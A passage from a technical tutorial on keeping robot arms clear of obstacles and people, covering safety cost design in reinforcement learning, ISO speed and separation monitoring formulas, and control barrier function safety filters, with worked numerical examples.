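Another approach is to limit the highest cost at any single step instead of the total. In *MDPO*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026) train simulated robot hands, some mounted on arms. They note that a short violation adds little to a cumulative cost. Their program stores the highest cost so far, M, and at each step adds max(0, c − M) to a running total, where c is the current cost. By the end of an attempt, this total equals the highest cost reached. If c is penetration depth, the total is 0.16 for the laptop crossing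 at either speed and for hovering at that depth. In their tests on two tasks, policies trained with only a cumulative limit generally broke the per-step limit more often than policies trained with both limits.

### Zones thinner than a step

At 0.5 m/s and 20 checks a second, the arm moves 25 mm between checks. If the designer tracks the fingertip as a single point and marks the laptop's screen as a zone 10 mm thick, about 60% of straight crossings fall entirely between two checks. An indicator or penetration cost is zero for these crossings, and weighting it by speed still gives zero.

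A larger robot model or a margin makes a missed crossing less likely. The cup's sphere overlaps the same screen for 0.13 m of travel, so a head-on crossing would have to exceed 2.6 m/s to go unnoticed. A 0.05 m margin on each side makes the screen 0.11 m thick for the fingertip, so at 0.5 m/s a hinge cost is nonzero at four or more time steps. Feng and colleagues combine the costs from neighbouring time steps, aiming to keep the motion safe between them.

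Thin zones can also give misleading gradients. If the forearm passes right through the screen, the points on the far side are nearest to the far surface, so their gradients pull the arm further through while those of the points on the near side push it back. Ratliff and colleagues deal with this by working outwards from the base, which is always free of collision, and ignoring every point after the first one in collision.

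### Traps and narrow gaps

Suppose the cup is at y = 0.35 and its target is directly across the laptop at y = −0.35. A simple controller moves the cup in whichever direction most reduces the sum of the distance to the target and w times the hinge cost. Each centimetre the cup moves into the margin reduces the distance by 1 cm and raises the weighted penalty by w cm. If w is above 1, the cup stops at the edge of the margin. If w is below 1, it continues into the box. It doesn't go round the box in either case, because the penalty has no sideways slope at that point. With CHOMP's quadratic cost and w = 2, the cup would stop 0.025 m from the box, halfway into the margin.

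The stopping point is a local minimum, where every small move makes the total worse even though a much better position exists elsewhere. Khatib acknowledged that local minima occur in cluttered scenes and proposed that a higher-level planner supply intermediate goals. Other remedies change the forces. *Distance Field Driven Reinforcement Learning for Reactive and Robust Collision Avoidance* (2026) adds a small sideways force to Khatib's potential, and *Towards Local Minima-free Robotic Navigation* adds a term that drives the robot away from a local minimum once the program detects it.

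Optimising a whole path at once avoids many local minima. Ratliff and colleagues tested CHOMP on 105 planning problems, made by pairing 15 arm positions from household tasks such as taking an item from a cupboard. The planner started from a straight line in joint angles, which could pass through obstacles, and found a collision-free path in 99 cases. They report that even a version with added randomness gets stuck in local minima on some harder problems when time is limited.

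Margins also close gaps that the arm could physically pass through. The cup's sphere is 0.12 m wide, so with a 0.05 m margin it needs a gap of 0.22 m to pass without cost. A gap of 0.18 m between the laptop zone and a shelf would leave only 0.03 m on each side. A rule that h must never be negative forbids that route, while a weighted cost allows it with a penalty, which may create a cost barrier at the entrance.

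*Potential Field Methods and Their Inherent Limitations for Mobile Robot Navigation* (Koren and Borenstein, 1991) describes problems with using repulsive forces to keep a wheeled robot away from obstacles. The combined repulsion from two close obstacles, such as the sides of a door frame, points straight away from the opening, so the robot may turn back. In a narrow corridor, a sudden change in the wall made their robot swing from side to side and eventually collide. Their stability condition requires the cube of the corridor's width to exceed an amount proportional to the robot's speed and its delays, so doubling the speed raises the minimum width by about 26%. Koren and Borenstein abandoned potential fields as a result. These figures don't carry over to an arm, which moves differently from a wheeled base, but a delayed response to a steep repulsive force can make an arm oscillate too.

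### Choosing the margin and the weight

The margin has to cover the distance the arm travels before it can stop. Khatib says that the range of the repulsive field depends on the end effector's speed and its ability to decelerate. Suppose the arm can brake at 2 m/s². At 0.25 m/s it needs about 0.016 m to stop, and it can move another 0.0125 m before the next check. Adding 0.017 m for possible error from 20 mm voxels gives 0.045 m, just within the laptop's 0.05 m margin. At 0.5 m/s the total is about 0.105 m, so the margin is too small. People also move, so safety standards use a fuller calculation for the distance to a person.

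A policy can learn to keep less clearance than the range of its distance penalty. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated Franka arm to reach past two pillars whose size and exact position the policy could not observe. With only a collision penalty, the policy brought the end effector within 9.6 mm of the pillars. Adding a quadratic penalty that began 80 mm from their surface raised the minimum clearance to 47.9 mm and made the path about 19% longer. The arm probably came well inside the 80 mm because a quadratic penalty is almost flat near its outer edge, where a shorter path improves the reward more than extra clearance does. A designer who needs 50 mm of clearance should therefore start such a penalty further out and measure the result.

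The extra clearance helped when the pillars got wider. Hao increased their radius from 30 mm to as much as 55 mm without retraining the policies. Policies trained with the quadratic penalty still reached the goal without a collision more than 88% of the time, while those trained without it fell below 10% at the largest radius.

A heavier collision penalty was a poor substitute for a distance-based cost. When Hao made the penalty 25 to 50 times larger, only one or two training runs in ten produced a margin. A larger weight raises the jump in cost at the pillar's surface but leaves the cost flat everywhere outside it, so a path that skims the pillar has the same cost as one that keeps well clear.

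Weights are hard to set because they balance unlike quantities. In GPMP2, the designer sets the weight through a variance, and a smaller variance means a heavier penalty. With a margin of 0.05 m and a standard deviation of 0.01 m, the penalty for touching the obstacle is (0.05/0.01)² = 25. Doubling the standard deviation to 0.02 m reduces the penalty to 6.25. *Using CHOMP Planner*, from the documentation for the widely used planning library MoveIt, describes an obstacle weight of 0 as ignoring obstacles and a weight of 1 as a hard constraint, although a penalty with any finite weight is still soft.

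In training, a policy can sometimes earn a higher total score by accepting such a penalty than by avoiding it. Suppose the task reward penalises distance travelled, and the robot loses 30 points by taking the detour round the laptop. With an indicator cost of 1 per step, it loses 34 points by crossing at 0.25 m/s, so it takes the detour. At 0.5 m/s it loses only 17 by crossing, so a policy that learns to move faster will carry the water over the laptop. Raising the weight on the indicator cost to 2 would fix this at 0.5 m/s, but not at 1 m/s.

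Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of trade-off in *CRAX*, a set of simulated tasks for safe learning. A learner that simply subtracted the cost from the reward stayed within the safety budget in 88% of environments at the easiest level, 38% at the middle level and 25% at the hardest. A method that adjusts the weight automatically during training averaged 96% across the three levels but did not reach high rewards.

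### Costs in current benchmarks

CRAX has eight tasks. Five of them charge the robot for where it is, and the other three limit speed, foot contact and height. These are the costs for the tasks with forbidden regions, where D is the distance to a hazard's centre, r is the hazard's radius, and a, b and β are weights:

| CRAX task | Robot | Cost at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Flat two-link arm | β for each hazard that any part of the arm overlaps |
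| Goal and Push | Mobile robots | a·max(0, 1 − D/r) for each round hazard; a for each square hazard the robot is in; a fixed cost for touching each solid hazard |
| Circle | Mobile robots | The hazard cost, plus b when the robot is outside the boundary |
| Pathway | Walking robots | β·max(0, 1 − D/r)² for each hazard, using the foot that is deepest in it, plus a fixed cost for falling |

| CRAX task | Robot | Cost at each step |
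|---|---|---|

| Velocity | Mobile and walking robots | A fixed cost when the speed exceeds a limit |
| Height | Humanoid | A hinge cost, proportional to the height above a limit |
| Lift | Six-legged robot | β for each restricted foot that touches the floor |

The region costs are all zero until the robot reaches the edge of a hazard, so passing just outside one adds no cost. In Reach, the program tests sampled points along both links, so it can miss a small overlap. Dividing by the radius gives the same intrusion a higher cost in a smaller hazard. A robot 0.05 m inside the edge has a cost of 0.5a if the radius is 0.10 m, and 0.1a if it is 0.50 m.

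Tomilin and colleagues based Goal, Push and Circle on Safety-Gymnasium, where hazards are areas on the floor. They packed the hazards in Goal and Push more densely, so scores on these tasks are not comparable with Safety-Gymnasium scores. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) takes tasks from Safety Gym, the predecessor of Safety-Gymnasium, and from two related suites. In its navigation tasks, the robot incurs a cost of 1 when it hits a hazard or a pillar, with separate budgets of 25 for hazards and 20 for pillars. CRAX also uses a budget of 25. With a budget of 25 in the laptop scene, the fast crossing, at 17, would count as safe and the slow one, at 34, would not.

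Benchmarks with full-sized arms use other definitions. ReDMan, which covers robot hands and arms, mostly uses binary costs. Zhou and colleagues replaced these with continuous costs to reflect how severe a violation was. *Learning Reach-Avoid Task with Reinforcement Learning* (Weihing and Eivazi, 2026) uses a hinge for two common arms, the UR5e and the Franka. Each link's penalty is proportional to max(0, 1 − D/τ), where D is the distance from one reference point on the link to the obstacle's surface and τ is the distance at which the penalty begins. The method sums the penalties over all links and includes the total in the reward, so there is no separate cost or budget.

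Their best policies reached the target without a collision in 86.8% of attempts with the UR5e and 95.2% with the Franka. A policy trained without an obstacle still succeeded in 86.6% of attempts when one was present, and hit the obstacle in only 10.3%, because a randomly placed obstacle is often out of the way. A high success rate on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence of the penalty's effect unless the same arm has also run without the penalty.

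## How far should a moving arm stay from a person?

The margin around a stationary object such as a laptop only has to cover measurement errors and the arm's own movement, but the margin around a person must also cover how far they can walk towards the arm while it brakes. Industrial safety standards deal with this through speed and separation monitoring. Sensors track the distance between the robot and the nearest person, and the robot slows down or stops early enough to be stationary before the person can reach it. The person can still bump into the arm after it has stopped.

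According to *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells* (Marvel and Norcross, 2016), observer systems outside the robot monitor speed and separation. They must detect a person while the robot still has room to stop. The protective separation distance is the distance at which the robot must begin to stop. It is the required margin in the safety function h, but it changes with the speeds of the arm and the person.

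### Adding up the protective separation distance

Suppose a person and an arm are moving straight towards each other at speeds v_h and v_r. The system takes a reaction time T_r to detect the person and apply the brakes, and the arm then takes a stopping time T_s to come to rest. The protective separation distance is the sum of six terms:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

The person keeps walking during the arm's reaction time T_r and stopping time T_s, and covers S_h = v_h(T_r + T_s). The arm continues at full speed during the reaction time, covering S_r = v_r·T_r, and then travels its stopping distance, S_s. If it brakes at a constant deceleration a, its average speed while stopping is half its initial speed, so S_s = ½v_r·T_s = v_r²/(2a). Assuming the arm keeps its full speed until the end of T_s gives a more cautious value, v_r·T_s.

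The intrusion distance C is how far a hand or other body part can get past the sensor's boundary before the sensor responds. Z_d and Z_r are the uncertainties in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

Zhang, Faris and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace*, give values for a UR5 arm that works beside people's hands. They assume a human speed of 0.8 m/s because the workspace is small. The last column of this table uses 1.6 m/s, a standard walking speed.

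| Term | Calculation | Human at 0.8 m/s (m) | Human at 1.6 m/s (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human travel, S_h | v_h × (0.08 + 0.15 s) | 0.184 | 0.368 |
| Robot travel while reacting, S_r | 0.3 m/s × 0.08 s | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| Stopping distance at full speed, S_s | 0.3 m/s × 0.15 s | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| Intrusion distance, C | given | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Position uncertainties, Z_d + Z_r | 0.02 m + 0.02 m | 0.04 | 0.04 |
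| Total | | 0.373 | 0.557 |

Zhang and colleagues assume the arm brakes at a constant rate, which halves the stopping distance and reduces the first total to 0.35 m. Their values imply a deceleration of 2 m/s². The calculations below also assume constant braking.

If the arm moves at 0.6 m/s and brakes with the same deceleration, it needs 0.30 s to stop, and the protective separation distance rises from 0.35 to 0.56 m. The arm's travel accounts for 0.09 m of the increase, and the other 0.12 m is the extra distance the person walks while the arm is stopping.

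Leaving out a delay makes the calculated distance too small. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* explains that the calculation must include worst-case software times and the sensor's update rate. The camera in Zhang and colleagues' experiments located hands only ten times a second. Adding that 0.1 s interval to the reaction time would raise the total from 0.35 to 0.46 m, unless the intrusion distance already covers it. The deep-learning framework omits the stopping distance because it is designed to keep the robot from having to stop. This would matter little at 0.3 m/s, but at 1 m/s and a deceleration of 2 m/s² the omitted distance is 0.25 m.

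The formula uses the speeds at which the arm and person approach each other, so the required distance changes from moment to moment. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* notes that systems generally calculate this distance for every pair of robot part and body part. The study simplifies the calculation by treating the person as one rigid body.

### What the standards require

The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 moved the separation formulas into its Annex L. This annex is normative, meaning a robot installation must follow it to comply with the standard.

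ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (ISO 10218-2, 2025) covers industrial workplaces that the public cannot freely enter. It excludes consumer products, medical uses and service robots in places open to the public. If the arm with the cup of water were in someone's kitchen, the designer could still use the formula, but doing so would not make the robot compliant with the standard.

A separate standard, ISO 13855, sets human approach speeds for machinery in general. According to *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from the safety equipment maker Pilz, the 2024 edition uses 1.6 m/s for walking and 2.0 m/s for arm and hand movements. If 2.0 m/s gives a distance of more than 0.5 m, the designer may recalculate with 1.6 m/s, but the result must be at least 0.5 m. In the example, with the full-speed stopping distance, 2.0 m/s gives 0.65 m, so the designer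 could recalculate with 1.6 m/s and use 0.56 m instead.

The 2024 edition also covers moving hazards and accounts for any acceleration before the brakes take effect. If the arm in the example accelerates at 2 m/s² during its 0.08 s reaction time, it travels 6 mm farther before it starts braking.

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the standard that contains these speeds, excludes running, jumping and falling, and applies only to people aged 14 or over. If someone ran towards the arm in the example at 3 m/s, the protective separation distance would be 0.86 m.

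ISO 10218-2 cites the 2010 edition of ISO 13855, and only the cited edition applies, so the 2024 edition doesn't automatically apply to robot cells. Both editions use a walking speed of 1.6 m/s. If ISO 10218-2 and ISO 13855 conflict, ISO 10218-2 takes precedence for robots because it covers a specific type of machine.

### Turning the distance into a speed limit

A robot controller often needs the reverse calculation, which gives the highest speed allowed at the current distance S. With even braking, S_p is a quadratic function of v_r, and setting S_p equal to S gives the limit. Tonola, Faroni and colleagues (2025), in *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications*, write it as

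v_max = √(v_h² + (a·T_r)² − 2a(C − S)) − a·T_r − v_h,

where C now includes the position uncertainties. For the UR5 example, C is 0.12 m. The limit falls to zero at a distance of C + v_h·T_r, which is 0.184 m for a human speed of 0.8 m/s and 0.248 m for 1.6 m/s.

Many robot cells use a simpler rule, a linear speed ramp. The robot stops when a person enters an inner "protective" field and runs at full speed when nobody is inside an outer "warning" field. Between the two boundaries, its speed increases linearly with the person's distance. Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026) found in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* that this ramp was sufficient in the factory cells they studied and easy for a safety assessor to understand.

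The ramp in this table starts at 0.184 m and reaches the full speed of 1.09 m/s at 1 m:

| Distance to the person (m) | Limit, human at 0.8 m/s (m/s) | Linear ramp, human at 0.8 m/s (m/s) | Limit, human at 1.6 m/s (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 1.00 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 0.71 |

The speed limit rises more slowly as the distance grows, so a straight ramp between two points on the curve stays below it and is safe but slower than necessary. If the designer moved the outer boundary in to 0.75 m and kept the same full speed, the ramp would allow 0.61 m/s at 0.50 m, above the limit of 0.52 m/s.

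Both rules reduce the situation to a distance and a speed. A more detailed method calculates the human reachable set, which is every place the person's body could reach before the robot stops. In *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024), a program plans one short step along the robot's path in each control cycle, followed by a complete braking manoeuvre. It calculates the space each robot link could occupy during this motion, and the space each body part could occupy if it moved at up to 1.6 m/s in any direction. The calculation for the body also allows for measurement error and delay.

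If the two spaces don't overlap at any time, the robot takes the step. Otherwise it carries out the last braking manoeuvre that passed the check. The robot starts from rest and always has a checked way to stop, so it remains safe as long as the assumptions about human speed and measurement error hold.

In the time the UR5 takes to react and stop, a hand moving at 1.6 m/s could reach any point within 0.37 m, the same distance as the human travel in the formula. The advantage comes from using the robot's planned path. An arm about to turn away from the hand may be able to keep moving when a rule based on its current distance and speed would slow it down.

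### A training cost based on the shortfall

A designer can train a policy to respect the same distance by charging it for the shortfall in separation:

c = max(0, S_p(v_r, v_h) − S) while the arm is moving, and c = 0 when it is stationary.

The shortfall cost is the hinge cost from the previous section with a margin that depends on speed. Suppose a hand is 0.30 m from the arm. With a fixed margin of 0.35 m, the cost is 0.05 at any speed, so the arm can reduce it only by moving away. The shortfall cost is also 0.05 when the arm moves at 0.3 m/s, but it falls to zero if the arm slows to 0.2 m/s.

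It also removes the incentive to hurry through a violation. In this example, an arm moves from 0.50 m to 0.20 m from a hand at constant speed, with 20 time steps a second and the cost averaged over each step:

| Arm speed (m/s) | Protective separation distance (m) | Total cost with a fixed 0.35 m margin | Total shortfall cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.26 | 1.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
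| 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 1.64 |

With the fixed margin, the fastest approach costs least. With the shortfall cost, it costs most.

The policy can't predict the shortfall cost from a single camera image, because the cost depends on speeds as well as positions. The cost also depends on what the person does. If people in the training simulation often reach suddenly towards the arm, the policy may learn to move slowly everywhere, but if they always keep clear, it gets little practice at slowing down. With a fixed v_h of 1.6 m/s, the policy doesn't need to estimate the person's speed, but it still has to learn from realistic changes in distance.

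Tonola and colleagues use the speed limit in a planning cost instead. Their planner estimates how much a separate safety module would slow the robot on each part of a path, then searches for the path with the shortest expected duration. They assume a human speed of 1.6 m/s, a reaction time of 0.15 s, a deceleration of 2.5 m/s² and a C of 0.25 m. At a distance of 1 m, these values allow the arm to approach at 0.56 m/s. If the arm would normally approach at 1 m/s there, the planner estimates that the stretch will take about 1.8 times as long, so a longer route away from the person may be faster. The safety module still enforces the limit if the planner is wrong. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) uses a control barrier function to enforce separation.

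### Measured violations, time and space

Zhang and colleagues measured how often a UR5 came too close to people who were placing blocks on the same table. Their controller pushed the arm away from a tracked hand as if a spring connected them. They varied the maximum force of this virtual spring and the distance at which the force peaked. Five people tested each setting, in trials that lasted more than a minute:

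| Avoidance setting | Closest distance (cm) | Time closer than 0.35 m (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 N, peaking at 0.09 m | 21.8 ± 2.0 | 4.6 ± 1.8 |
| 60 N, peaking at 0.09 m | 24.4 ± 4.7 | 2.3 ± 1.1 |
| 40 N, peaking at 0.18 m | 24.8 ± 9.1 | 0.9 ± 0.9 |
| 60 N, peaking at 0.18 m | 30.0 ± 9.8 | 0.5 ± 0.5 |
| 40 N, peaking at 0.09 m, with a virtual damper | 19.9 ± 2.9 | 4.1 ± 0.5 |

The strongest, longest-range spring reduced the time spent too close by almost 90%. The damper, which resisted movement of the hand and arm towards each other, made little difference. Zhang and colleagues calculated the 0.35 m threshold for the arm's top speed, so some of the time counted as too close may have been acceptable because the arm was moving slowly. But they measured distance only from the end effector to the hand, so the results don't show how close the robot's elbow came to the person.

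Tonola and colleagues measured how much time separation rules add to a robot's movements. A UR10e arm moved between two points while a person, or a mannequin in simulation, worked at the same table for 5, 10 or 20 seconds. For each duration, they ran each method 50 times in simulation and 20 times on the real robot. In the 20-second simulations, their planner cut execution time by about 60% compared with two alternatives, one that only slowed the robot down and one that also looked for shorter collision-free paths but ignored the slowdown when choosing them. The advantage was smaller on the real robot, which ran at 30% of its maximum speed and often had not reached the changed part of the path by the time the person left.

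Bajrami and colleagues examined the size of the protective field in two working factory cells. Designers usually set this field for the worst case, without data on where people walk. The researchers recorded people's positions with a depth camera over several shifts and distinguished those working at the cell from those passing by. They then replayed the recorded movements against several possible fields and counted the stops each field would have caused. Their program recommended the field with the lowest expected loss of time, counting both stops and slower robot movement.

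In the cell described in detail, the recommended safety distance fell from 1.744 m to 1.435 m. Productivity rose by an average of 9% across the two cells.

Even with the camera data, the safety formula required every field to allow for a person walking at 1.6 m/s, including in places where people rarely went. A smaller field therefore requires a slower robot or harder braking. For example, if an arm moves at 1 m/s, brakes at 2 m/s² and has a reaction time of 0.1 s, cutting the field by 0.31 m means slowing to about 0.77 m/s. Slowing the arm can still save time overall if fewer passers-by trigger a stop. A safety engineer reviewed each recommendation, and the camera never controlled the robot, so a tracking error could lead to a poor recommendation but could not disable the existing protection.

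The 9% figure comes from only two cells, so it is weak evidence of what other factories would gain. Bajrami and colleagues could not recruit more companies. The two that took part were reluctant to change a safety design that had already passed its acceptance test, because any change requires a new risk assessment. The researchers conclude that the method would be most useful before a cell enters service.

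### The objection that the distance is too large for close work

People and robots often have to work less than half a metre apart, and a robot that keeps stopping is of little use. Lagomarsino, Lorenzini and colleagues argue in *PRO-MIND* (2024) that speed and separation monitoring often causes delays and unnecessary idle time. Bajrami and colleagues cite a 2025 study of German companies that install robots, in which 75% said that safety standards limit the performance of collaborative robots. They named ISO/TS 15066 most often.

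Thumm and colleagues measured how much of this loss comes from using a fixed zone. They recorded six people doing five tasks in a robot's workspace, including stacking blocks, driving screws and assembling parts, while the robot was switched off. This gave 30 three-minute recordings. They then simulated how far the robot would have got along its planned path under different safety rules, as a percentage of its progress with no safety rule:

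| Safety rule | Progress (%) |
|---|---|
| Stop if any body part is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8 ± 10.7 |
| Stop only when the human and robot reachable sets would overlap | 59.2 ± 19.7 |
| Allow contact, but limit its energy | 92.6 ± 6.3 |

The fixed zone did badly because every task placed people close to the robot. Replacing it with reachable sets let the robot make more than half of its normal progress and still stopped it before contact. The recorded people could not react to the simulated robot, but results were similar in tests with a real arm, which made 55.9% of its normal progress with reachable sets and 93.7% with limited contact.

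Updating the zone while the robot runs can also save time without permitting contact. Bajrami and colleagues report that an earlier method by Scalera and colleagues, which recalculated safety zones from the robot's braking ability, cut total task time by up to 60.8% compared with fixed zones and by up to 26.5% compared with a similar method that also used changing zones. These results came from simulations or laboratory tests with ideal tracking of the person.

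Other methods use more information about who or what is approaching. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring* proposes distinguishing people from machines, such as automated vehicles delivering parts, to improve efficiency. Assuming that a person moves at constant speed can cause unnecessary stops, so Parma and colleagues use measured human acceleration to predict the smallest separation as the robot stops.

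Lagomarsino and colleagues let the robot come closer when a camera shows that the person is watching it, and keep it further away when the person is distracted. Watching the robot may help someone avoid it, but doesn't shorten the robot's reaction time or stopping distance, so the smallest zone would still have to meet the separation formula.

None of these methods lets the arm keep moving while someone reaches right up to it. In the UR5 example, the arm must be stationary when a hand is within 0.184 m, even if the hand moves at only 0.8 m/s. For tasks such as handing someone a part, the robot must either stop and let the person take it or work under rules that permit contact and limit its force or energy.

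## What does a control barrier function add to a distance cost?

A distance cost discourages a robot from entering a keep-out zone but does not forbid it. A control barrier function adds a limit on how fast the safety function h may fall. A robot that starts in a safe state and obeys this limit at every moment stays safe. A safety filter usually enforces the limit while the robot is running.

### The barrier condition

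A program controls the robot's position only through its motion, so to keep h at zero or above it needs a rule about ḣ, the rate at which h changes. A system stays in the safe set exactly when ḣ is zero or more wherever h is zero. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces this rule to work by Nagumo in the 1940s. The rule applies only at the boundary, so a cup could approach the laptop at full speed and then have to stop instantly. Requiring ḣ to be zero or more everywhere would avoid the sudden stop, but the cup could then never move closer to the laptop, even from the far end of the table.

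The barrier condition lies between the two:

ḣ ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive number with units of "per second". When h is large, it may fall quickly. As h shrinks, the permitted rate shrinks with it, and at h = 0 no further fall is allowed. The function h is a control barrier function if, in every state, the robot has at least one available action that satisfies the condition. The general definition replaces αh with any continuous, increasing function of h that is zero at h = 0. *Grasp Execution Without a Planner* (2026) describes the linear version as the standard choice for arms that take velocity commands.

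The proof of safety takes two lines. Multiply h by e^(αt) and differentiate:

d/dt (e^(αt) h) = e^(αt) (ḣ + αh) ≥ 0.

The product h(t)e^(αt) therefore never falls below its starting value, h(0), so h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt). If h(0) is zero or more, h stays zero or more at every later time. Control theorists call this property forward invariance.

The condition also helps a robot that is already in an unsafe state. In the first laptop example, h was −0.01 m. With α = 1 per second, the condition requires h to rise by at least 0.01 m/s, so the cup must back away. Ames and colleagues point out that this is useful in practice because noise and modelling errors can push a robot out of the safe set. Wu and colleagues prefer signed to unsigned distance for the same reason.

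Ames and colleagues also give a converse. Under some technical assumptions, if a controller can keep the robot inside a bounded safe set, then h satisfies the general form of the barrier condition on that set. The condition therefore doesn't rule out any such set.

### Changing the action as little as possible

Suppose the policy commands a velocity u_π. The filter looks for the closest velocity u that satisfies the barrier condition:

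minimise ‖u − u_π‖² subject to ∇h · u ≥ −αh.

This is a quadratic program, an optimisation problem with a squared objective and linear constraints. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives the same program with a further restriction, that u must be a command the robot can carry out. With a single barrier constraint and no such restriction, the program has a closed solution, which Singletary, Klingebiel and colleagues (2020), in *Comparative Analysis of Control Barrier Functions and Artificial Potential Fields*, write out. In the notation used here, it is

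u = u_π + max(0, −(∇h · u_π + αh)) ∇h/‖∇h‖².

If the policy's command already satisfies the condition, the filter doesn't change it. Otherwise, the filter adds just enough velocity along the gradient, away from the zone, to satisfy the condition.

In the laptop scene, suppose the cup is at y = 0.35, where its clearance is 0.14 m. There is no extra margin, so h is also 0.14 m. The policy commands 0.3 m/s straight towards the box. With α = 1 per second, h may fall at no more than 0.14 m/s, so the filter cuts the approach speed to 0.14 m/s. If the command also included 0.2 m/s parallel to the face of the box, that part would pass through unchanged. With α = 10, the limit at this distance is 1.4 m/s and the filter does nothing until the clearance is down to 0.03 m:

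| Clearance (m) | Approach speed with α = 1 (m/s) | Approach speed with α = 10 (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The cup takes 2.6 seconds to get from 0.14 m to 0.01 m with α = 1, and about 0.5 seconds with α = 10. A small α slows the robot near anything it has to avoid, while a large α lets it brake late.

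When the policy commands joint velocities, the filter uses the gradient of the clearance with respect to the joint angles. For the flat two-link arm with its tip at x = 0.40 and y = 0.40, the tip's clearance is 0.19 m, and turning the shoulder changes it by 0.4 m per radian. If the policy turns the shoulder towards the box at 1 rad/s, the tip approaches at 0.4 m/s. With α = 1, the filter slows the shoulder to 0.475 rad/s, which reduces the approach speed to 0.19 m/s. It doesn't change the elbow command, because turning the elbow in this pose doesn't immediately change the tip's clearance.

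That calculation protects only the tip. To protect the whole arm, the designer can write one constraint for each combination of robot part and keep-out zone. A numerical solver then has to find the command closest to the original one that satisfies every constraint.

### When the arm cannot brake in time

So far, the arm has changed velocity instantly, but a real arm has momentum. With α = 10, the filter starts to act at a clearance of 0.03 m, when the cup is moving at 0.3 m/s. The speed limit is 10h, so at that speed it falls at 10 × 0.3 = 3 m/s². An arm that can brake at only 2 m/s² exceeds the limit, and the proof no longer applies.

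The cup would still stop in time here if the arm braked fully at once, because stopping from 0.3 m/s at 2 m/s² takes 0.0225 m. At 0.6 m/s, the filter would start to act 0.06 m from the box, but the arm would need 0.09 m to stop, so the cup would end up 0.03 m inside the box. For the arm to always be able to follow the limit, α must be no more than the maximum deceleration divided by the speed, which is about 6.7 per second at 0.3 m/s and 3.3 per second at 0.6 m/s.

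Singletary and colleagues found the same effect in a simulation. A point robot had to pass two obstacles while a filter limited its commanded velocity, but the robot could only approach that velocity gradually. It stayed safe with α at 0.5 and 1 but came too close to an obstacle with α at 2. *Grasp Execution Without a Planner* shows that a velocity filter does protect an arm with momentum if the arm's low-level controller brings the actual velocity to the commanded one exponentially fast and the designer shrinks the safe set to allow for the remaining error.

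A more direct solution is to include the braking distance in the safety function:

h = clearance − v²/(2a),

where v is the speed towards the zone and a is the maximum deceleration. The filter now chooses the arm's acceleration instead of its velocity. If the arm brakes at a rate b, then ḣ = −v + vb/a. At full braking, b equals a and ḣ is zero. The arm therefore always has an action that stops h from falling, whatever the value of α. At 0.3 m/s with α = 10, the filter starts to brake gently at a clearance of 0.0525 m and never needs more than 2 m/s².

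Ames and colleagues describe a general version of this method. The designer chooses a backup manoeuvre, such as hard braking or swerving, and defines h as the smallest clearance the robot would have if it began the manoeuvre now. Under mild conditions, this h is a control barrier function, and the backup manoeuvre always satisfies the barrier condition. The safe set is smaller than before because it leaves out states where the robot has some clearance but is moving too fast for the manoeuvre to work.

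Another option is a higher-order barrier, which keeps h as the plain clearance and applies the barrier condition twice. Acceleration doesn't change the clearance's rate of change immediately, so the designer defines a second function,

h₁ = ḣ + p₁h,

and requires ḣ₁ ≥ −p₂h₁. If h₁ starts at zero or more, it stays there, which means that ḣ ≥ −p₁h, and h also stays at zero or more. The robot has to start with both functions non-negative, so it can't start too close to the zone and moving quickly towards it.

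With p₁ and p₂ both at 10 per second, a cup moving at 0.3 m/s starts braking at a clearance of 0.06 m, and its deceleration peaks at 1.1 m/s². At 0.6 m/s, the peak is 2.2 m/s², which is more than the arm can manage, so the designer still has to check the gains against the arm's limits. *Control Barrier Functions for Mechanical Systems* (2019) uses a similar construction to keep speeds low near the boundary, where a fast robot would need large forces to stay safe. *Safety-Critical Kinematic Control of Robotic Systems* (2020) subtracts the robot's kinetic energy from a multiple of the distance, so a heavy or fast arm has to keep further away.

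### States with no way out

Braking distance is easy to calculate for a cup moving straight at a box. For an arm that can swerve, stop some joints faster than others or run into a second obstacle, the states from which it can no longer avoid a violation are harder to find. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a mathematical method for finding them. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, give its central equation for a robot that acts in discrete steps:

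V(s) = min{ℓ(s), max over actions a of V(s′)}.

Here s is the current state, including speeds, and s′ is the state that follows action a. The function ℓ is typically the signed distance to the forbidden region. V(s) is the smallest value ℓ will ever take if the robot acts as well as possible from now on. If V(s) is negative, the robot will enter the region whatever it does.

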